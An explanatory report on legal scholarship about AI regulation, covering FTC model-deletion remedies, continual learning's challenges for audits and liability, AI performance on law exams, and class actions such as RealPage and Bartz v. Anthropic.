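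Her review also covered an article by Christina Lee, who argues that the FTC has been using two different remedies that look alike. One targets a model because it was built with illegal data, and resembles disgorgement. The other targets a model because its use is hurting people, much as a safety regulator would recall a dangerous product. Lee sees the second in the Rite Aid case, where the FTC objected to how the chain used face recognition as well as how it gathered data. A recall does not require wrongdoing, and it can start with a warning or a repair.

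This is a useful correction to Wilf-Townsend's test. If a company trains a model entirely on lawful data and the model then discriminates, the share of its value that comes from unlawful data is zero, however much harm it does. The first step of the test is therefore irrelevant to such a model, though the later steps, on hardship and alternatives, still apply. Lee also points out that several companies may help build one AI system. Deleting a model can therefore hurt companies that merely built on it while leaving the one that broke the law unaffected.

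The FTC has become more reluctant to order deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador counted deleting data and algorithms among "the more extreme measures", but said all options were still open. On the same day, the agency announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required neither payment nor deletion. The agency had shown similar caution in another AI case in December 2025, when it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose software drafted reviews. The law firm Mintz (2026) notes that the commissioners who opposed the original order had complained of a lack of concrete evidence.

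Clarifai said in April that it had destroyed 3 million photos and the face-recognition models trained on them, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai did not say how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them, so it is hard to judge how much the company lost. A model built from photos handed over in 2014 may have been worth little by 2026, and losing it so late would hardly deter anyone.

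If the FTC seeks fewer deletion orders, requests for them will more often reach judges through private lawsuits. Those cases worried Wilf-Townsend most, because a private plaintiff has no reason to hold back for the public's sake.

### Models that keep learning

A deletion order assumes that a court can identify a finished model and the data behind it. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn, Will Our Regulations Be Able to Keep Up?*, an article for the law and national security publication Lawfare, Wilf-Townsend (2025) considered what would happen if models kept changing after release. In this process, called continual learning, a model updates what it has learned using information it encounters in use. Most models can work with new information during a session but do not change as a result.

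When the article appeared in December 2025, developers had only partly achieved continual learning. The coding company Cursor updated one of its models several times a day, and some AI labs offered "memory" features that carried information about a user into new sessions. No lab had released a general-purpose model that kept learning through everyday use.

Several kinds of regulation would work less well for such a model. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That amount is a rough measure of what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable if the model grows more capable after release. Safety audits could also become outdated. An auditor might find that a new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but months of work in a university laboratory could teach it enough to do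 so. Users could also weaken a developer's safeguards over time, perhaps without meaning to.

A legislature could require a new audit whenever a model changed by a certain amount. But if every user's copy learned separately, there could be a separate model to audit for each user.

Assigning liability would be even harder. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an agent who uses the product unintentionally changes it over time until it illegally discriminates against clients. The agent caused the change but probably could not have detected it, while the developer, which understands the technology far better, no longer controls what the model learns.

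He does not say which of them should pay. The software company may be the best candidate, since it chose to sell the tool to an industry with well-known rules against discrimination and could test for violations. But it might know much less about the underlying model than the developer. At present the developer usually has both the knowledge and the control, which makes it the obvious target for regulation, but continual learning could leave them with different companies.

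Governments might respond by monitoring models continuously, by limiting how developers let them change, or by making users responsible for more of the harm. Each option has drawbacks. Monitoring could intrude on users' privacy, and people might avoid a useful tool if they could be liable for what it learned. Much would also depend on whether the models ran on a developer's servers or on users' own computers, where changes would be harder to see.

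Deletion orders would run into similar trouble. A model could pick up unlawful data from one user long after its release, and a judge would have to decide whether to order the destruction of that user's version or of every version. Wilf-Townsend accepts that continual learning may never arrive, or may amount to little more than a better memory, but he advises lawmakers not to write rules that work only if it never arrives.

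### Law exams and legal work

Wilf-Townsend has also looked at how well AI models do legal work. For an early benchmark, *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer four real exams at the University of Minnesota, with 95 multiple-choice and 12 essay questions, and graded its answers blind. It averaged a C+, a passing grade.

In September 2025, Wilf-Townsend described on his blog, *Test Case*, how he had ChatGPT take and then grade his law school exam. In the best-known result from his 2025 tests, a different model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 60.2%, about an A- or B+. A raw score that low can earn a good grade because law professors generally grade students against one another, and hardly anyone gets close to full marks.

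The improvement on a C+ is large, but the two results come from different exams and different graders. A single exam is also a narrow test because it covers one course and supplies all the facts, while a practicing lawyer has to find out what happened and check that every case cited is real and still good law. AI companies have since released several generations of models, so the 2025 scores probably understate what current models can do.

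He has also written *Generated Legal Texts* with Kevin Tobia, a Georgetown colleague who studies how people interpret legal language. In February 2026 he wrote a post on his blog about how rarely people see practicing lawyers' responsible use of AI. Careless use is easy to notice because judges publicly sanction lawyers who file briefs with invented citations. A lawyer who checks an AI tool's work before filing gives judges nothing to write about, so published cases are a poor guide to how well the profession uses these tools.

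## Class actions over harms caused by AI

In his work on model deletion, Wilf-Townsend suggested that people with small claims over the same model should combine them. Wilf-Townsend (2026) devotes a full article to that idea, *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation*. By one count, state and federal legislators proposed 742 AI bills in the 2024 season. Most scholars were debating what such laws should forbid, while he considers how people could enforce them and whether class actions would be available.

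According to Wilf-Townsend, an AI tool makes claims easier to combine by letting a company put millions of people through one process, but it also makes them harder to combine by letting the company treat each person differently.

### Why he expects private suits to matter

If Meta releases a model, a health-technology firm adapts it, a hospital licenses the result, and a patient is harmed when a doctor uses it, the law could hold any of the four responsible. Wilf-Townsend writes that, at the extremes, AI tools could be like steel beams, where lawsuits usually target the manufacturer or the builder, or like word processors, where the person who types a false statement is responsible for it. He expects that enforcement will have to reach many scattered businesses as well as a few big developers. An agency with a small staff would probably pursue only the most obvious violations, while customers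 and employees are better placed to notice the rest.

The victims are also likely to be numerous and have similar claims. An investment adviser who misunderstands the law gives bad advice to her own clients, but a faulty recommendation tool can give it to every customer of the firm.

Proof can also be expensive. A plaintiff may need experts to test an algorithm and documents from the vendor that built it, and the vendor may fight hard to keep the algorithm secret. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a valid claim for $100,000 is worth bringing if the case costs $30,000 but not if it costs $200,000. High costs can turn even a large claim into a negative-value claim. If 100 people with the same claim shared the $200,000, each would pay $2,000. If the claims were for $500 each, it would take 400 people to break even.

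### One algorithm in place of many managers

People can share costs this way only if a court certifies the class. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart together for sex discrimination in pay and promotion. Local managers had made the decisions with considerable discretion, so proof that one had discriminated would not show whether another had. The majority found no "glue" holding together the reasons for all those decisions.

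Wilf-Townsend thinks certification would have been easier if Wal-Mart had used a single algorithm. Experts could have tested one tool for bias, and the company's decision to adopt it would have been common to everyone. He calls this the homogenizing effect. The court might still have had to work out what each woman had lost.

His main example is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Landlords used to keep records by hand and phone competitors to check prices. By 2020 they were using RealPage's software to manage 19.7 million units. Tenants later accused them of using it to fix rents. The landlords replied that they were free to reject the recommendations. If so, the case starts to resemble *Wal-Mart*, which involved many separate decision-makers. The tenants said RealPage policed the recommendations so closely that landlords had little choice.

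The dispute ended in a settlement, and a federal court in Tennessee has approved payments of nearly $360 million to renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling defendants denied wrongdoing. The official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, defines the class as people who paid rent between October 2018 and November 2025 on a property licensed to use the software. The definition does not depend on whether the landlord followed a recommendation, as one would expect from the homogenizing effect. But this is weak evidence, because defendants who want to settle have little reason to oppose certification, and a judge approving a settlement need not consider whether a trial would be manageable.

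Doctors and hospitals have brought similar suits against MultiPlan, which helps health insurers decide how much to pay them. MultiPlan once negotiated prices, but an estimated 100,000 health plans covering more than 60 million people now use its automated tool. Like the landlords, MultiPlan says its clients make their own decisions. In June 2025 a federal judge in Chicago let the main antitrust claims proceed, which shows that the theory can survive an early challenge, but the ruling did not address class certification. Wilf-Townsend notes that it is unclear whether the tool uses machine learning, so the case may be more relevant to automation in general than to AI.

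### Personalization and proof

When a company replaces a web page with a chatbot, a class action against it may become harder to pursue. Everyone who read the page saw the same statement, so a court could decide whether it was false for all of them at once. Chatbot conversations differ, partly because developers add randomness to what language models write. In a suit over deception, a court might have to examine what the chatbot told each customer.

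Wilf-Townsend calls this the differentiating effect and warns against overstating it. Human salespeople also say different things to different customers, so replacing them with a chatbot may not make certification any harder. A chatbot can at least leave transcripts, which another AI tool could help sort.

The third effect he describes is on proof, where one tool can be used to judge another. He imagines a cancer screening tool, Algorithm A, that its designers built negligently, and a better one, Algorithm Z, that meets the standard of care. Patients have a claim if A misdiagnosed them, Z would have been right, and the mistake injured them. Proving this would be very expensive for a single patient because experts would have to establish that Z was reliable. After that, the court could run every patient's data through Z at little extra cost, though it might still have to assess damages individually.

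Wilf-Townsend is unsure that judges will accept Algorithm Z in class actions. In *Wal-Mart* the Court rejected a plan to try a sample of the women's claims and apply the results to the others, which Justice Antonin Scalia called "Trial by Formula". But in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) it let meatpacking workers rely on an average of how long they took to put on protective gear, because each worker could have used the same evidence in a separate suit. Wilf-Townsend thinks Algorithm Z would probably be acceptable in an individual case, which helps under *Tyson*. Salib (2022) is more optimistic in *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions*. He reads the cases as requiring accurate results for each class member and argues that AI could supply them.

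The cancer example is relatively favorable to both men because later medical tests can often show who was ill. Without such a check, a court would have to rely on one model to evaluate another.

### Moving liability upstream

Lawmakers can make class actions easier by choosing whom to hold liable. Wilf-Townsend distinguishes upstream liability, for those who build an AI tool, from downstream liability, for those who deploy or use it. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, moved liability upstream by requiring developers of certain systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It did not allow class actions, because it left enforcement to the state's attorney general. But where private suits are possible, a rule like this helps plaintiffs bring class actions because a developer's design choices are usually the same for everyone.

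The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI concerns both the training of its models on Times articles and output that copies those articles. For a class based on training, a court would mainly have to determine whether each owner's work was in the data, but for a class based on output, it would have to compare texts one by one and perhaps ask whether a user had used prompts designed to make the model copy.

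*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors against the developer of Claude, concerned an even earlier step, the downloading of books. Judge William Alsup had held that training on books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites. In July 2025 he certified a class of copyright owners whose books were in two pirate libraries that Anthropic had downloaded, whether or not the company had trained on them, as MLex's *US judge certifies 'pirated books' class of copyright owners suing Anthropic* (2025) explains. Alsup wrote that the case "exemplifies the classic litigation that should be certified", according to the Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement*. He excluded a third library, Books3, because its files were less complete and identifying titles and authors could be too difficult, the law firm Benesch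 reports.

Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) objected that the decision overlooked how hard it is to establish who owns a book's rights. The parties partly addressed this by drawing up a fixed list. Under the *Order on Final Approval* (2026), only listed works count, and each needs a standard book identifier and a timely copyright registration. The list has about 482,000 books, but Anthropic had downloaded some seven million copies. Duplicates account for some of the gap, but the rule also excludes authors who had not registered in time.

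The court gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement on July 20, 2026. It pays about $3,000 a book, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of the books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement administrator planned to send the first payments, of about 70%, in the week of November 23. A special master can settle disputes between people who claim the same book, according to JND's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. The high claim rate suggests ownership was a manageable problem for the books on the list.

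Copyright law helped the authors because it lets owners of registered works seek statutory damages without proving a loss. These are normally at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 482,000 books, that comes to between about $360 million and $72 billion. A company facing damages in that range has a strong reason to settle once a court certifies the class.

The case fits Wilf-Townsend's framework closely, although Alsup certified the class seven months before the article appeared. The authors recovered money for piracy, and a class based only on training would raise other questions, so the case is not a full test of the framework.

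Upstream liability also has drawbacks. A developer may have little control over what its customers do, a problem Wilf-Townsend has raised about models that keep learning. He acknowledges that upstream liability would focus enforcement on fewer companies. This weakens his first argument for private suits, because an agency can watch a handful of developers much more easily than it can watch thousands of businesses.

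### Loosening the proof of causation

Lawmakers could also reduce what plaintiffs must prove about the effect of an AI tool. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant recorded a video interview for software that allegedly assessed applicants' honesty. Massachusetts forbids employers to make a lie detector test a condition of employment. If the software counts as a lie detector test, everyone who had to take it has a claim, whether or not it misjudged them or kept them from getting a job. Damages could be $500 per person. Suits under Illinois's biometric privacy law are similar, because the violation is collecting the data.

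Wilf-Townsend concedes that such rules can make a company pay far more than the harm it caused. They also raise the problem of standing, since *TransUnion* requires plaintiffs in federal court to show more than a statutory violation. The judge in *Baker* let the applicant proceed because CVS had allegedly failed to give a legally required notice, but warned that the missing notice might not be enough to give standing to people who had never taken the test.

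### Harms visible only in a group

Sometimes plaintiffs cannot prove causation no matter how much they spend. Wilf-Townsend adapts an example from *Newman v. Google*, in which creators alleged that YouTube's algorithm was racially biased. A judge called the general idea plausible but dismissed the case after the plaintiffs failed six times to plead it adequately. Wilf-Townsend's version assumes the plaintiffs have good statistical evidence.

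If a moderation tool rejects 1,200 of 10,000 videos by Black creators and 1,000 of 10,000 comparable videos by other creators, bias probably explains about 200 of the rejections, but nobody can tell which 200. Running the videos through a fairer tool would not identify those 200, because two tools can be equally fair overall and still disagree about a particular video. A Black creator who sued alone over a rejection could show only a one-in-six chance that bias had caused it, and civil courts usually require more than one in two.

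If each rejection cost a creator $300, bias did about $60,000 of harm. What the company pays depends on the rule:

| Rule | Payment to each of the 1,200 creators | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each creator must prove that bias caused the rejection | $0 | $0 |
| The court presumes that it did | $300 | $360,000 |
| The class shares damages for the estimated harm | $50 | $60,000 |

The last rule adapts a proposal that the legal scholar David Rosenberg made in 1984 for people exposed to toxic products. It makes the company pay for the harm it did, which should deter it by about the right amount. But the 200 creators whose videos were rejected because of bias get a sixth of what they are owed, and 1,000 others get money for rejections that would have happened anyway. Wilf-Townsend accepts these defects because the rule may still be better than paying nobody. Judges have so far been reluctant to adopt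 Rosenberg's proposal in cases about toxic products.

*TransUnion* is another obstacle in federal court, because every class member needs standing to recover damages. The creators could argue that being judged by a biased tool is itself an injury, much as Wilf-Townsend argued about discrimination in 2015. That argument is weaker in his other example, in which a brokerage's chatbot recommends high-profit products to 5,000 customers when a fair chatbot would have recommended them to only 4,000.

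His copyright example is harder still. A company trains a language model on books by many little-known authors, who sue for a share of its profits, and the court finds that the training was unlawful. The company shows that removing any one author's book would not have changed the model or its revenue, but the authors show that removing all their books would have left the model not good enough to sell. No single author therefore has a claim to the profits, even though the books together account for all of them.

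He admits that class action law generally cannot give a group a claim that none of its members has. Federal rules of procedure cannot create new rights, so allowing such a claim would require legislators to change the law or judges to stretch the flexible rules on unjust enrichment. Judges would also have to divide the profits among different groups. If the model had needed both the authors' books and a large archive of newspapers, each group could say that the company would have earned nothing without that group's material.

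### Arbitration clauses and public agencies

Many consumer and employment contracts send disputes to private arbitration and forbid class actions. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), merchants said the expert work needed to prove their antitrust claim would cost several hundred thousand dollars, while none of them could recover more than about $38,500. The Supreme Court still enforced the class-action waiver in their contracts. Wilf-Townsend predicts that proof will be similarly expensive in AI cases. He lists waivers among the obstacles to class actions and concedes that they can defeat even simple claims, but offers no way around them. State legislators, who introduced most of the AI bills he counts, generally cannot ban the waivers because federal arbitration law overrides such bans.

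Waivers usually bind only people who agreed to them. The authors in *Bartz* did not sue as Anthropic's customers, but a brokerage's customers have almost certainly signed a contract with it. Upstream liability may help plaintiffs avoid waivers because an injured person often has no contract with the developer.

In *Private Enforcement in the Artificial Intelligence Age*, a review published on November 26, Coleman (2026) finds Wilf-Townsend's case for aggregation convincing but cautious. She recommends it to civil procedure scholars, however little they know about AI. Her summary reverses one step of his argument. She writes that many claims will be negative-value because they cost little to litigate, while he worries about high costs. She also observes that he largely stays out of the long debate over whether private enforcement is good.

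People are already having that debate about AI. In a white paper for the Progressive Policy Institute (2025), Goldberg and Hansen argue that existing law already covers fraudulent and deceptive uses of AI and that public officials should enforce it. They expect private suits to enrich lawyers, often on behalf of people who were not injured. *TransUnion* already limits suits by uninjured people in federal court, though state courts can set their own rules. Lawyers' fees in *Bartz* were large at $101 million, but that is only about 7% of the settlement. Two firms left out of the award have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

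Wilf-Townsend replies that agencies may lack the money or the will to pursue most violations. He agrees that they could sometimes resolve mass claims more efficiently or fairly than courts, and he wants AI regulation to use more than lawsuits. The RealPage litigation gives his argument some support, because renters first sued in October 2022 and the Justice Department did not sue until August 2024. It offers less support for his view that victims often know more than officials, because the renters sued days after a ProPublica investigation of the software. State attorneys general later tried to join settlement talks in the private litigation. The judge again refused but said he would consider their objections, according to Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*.
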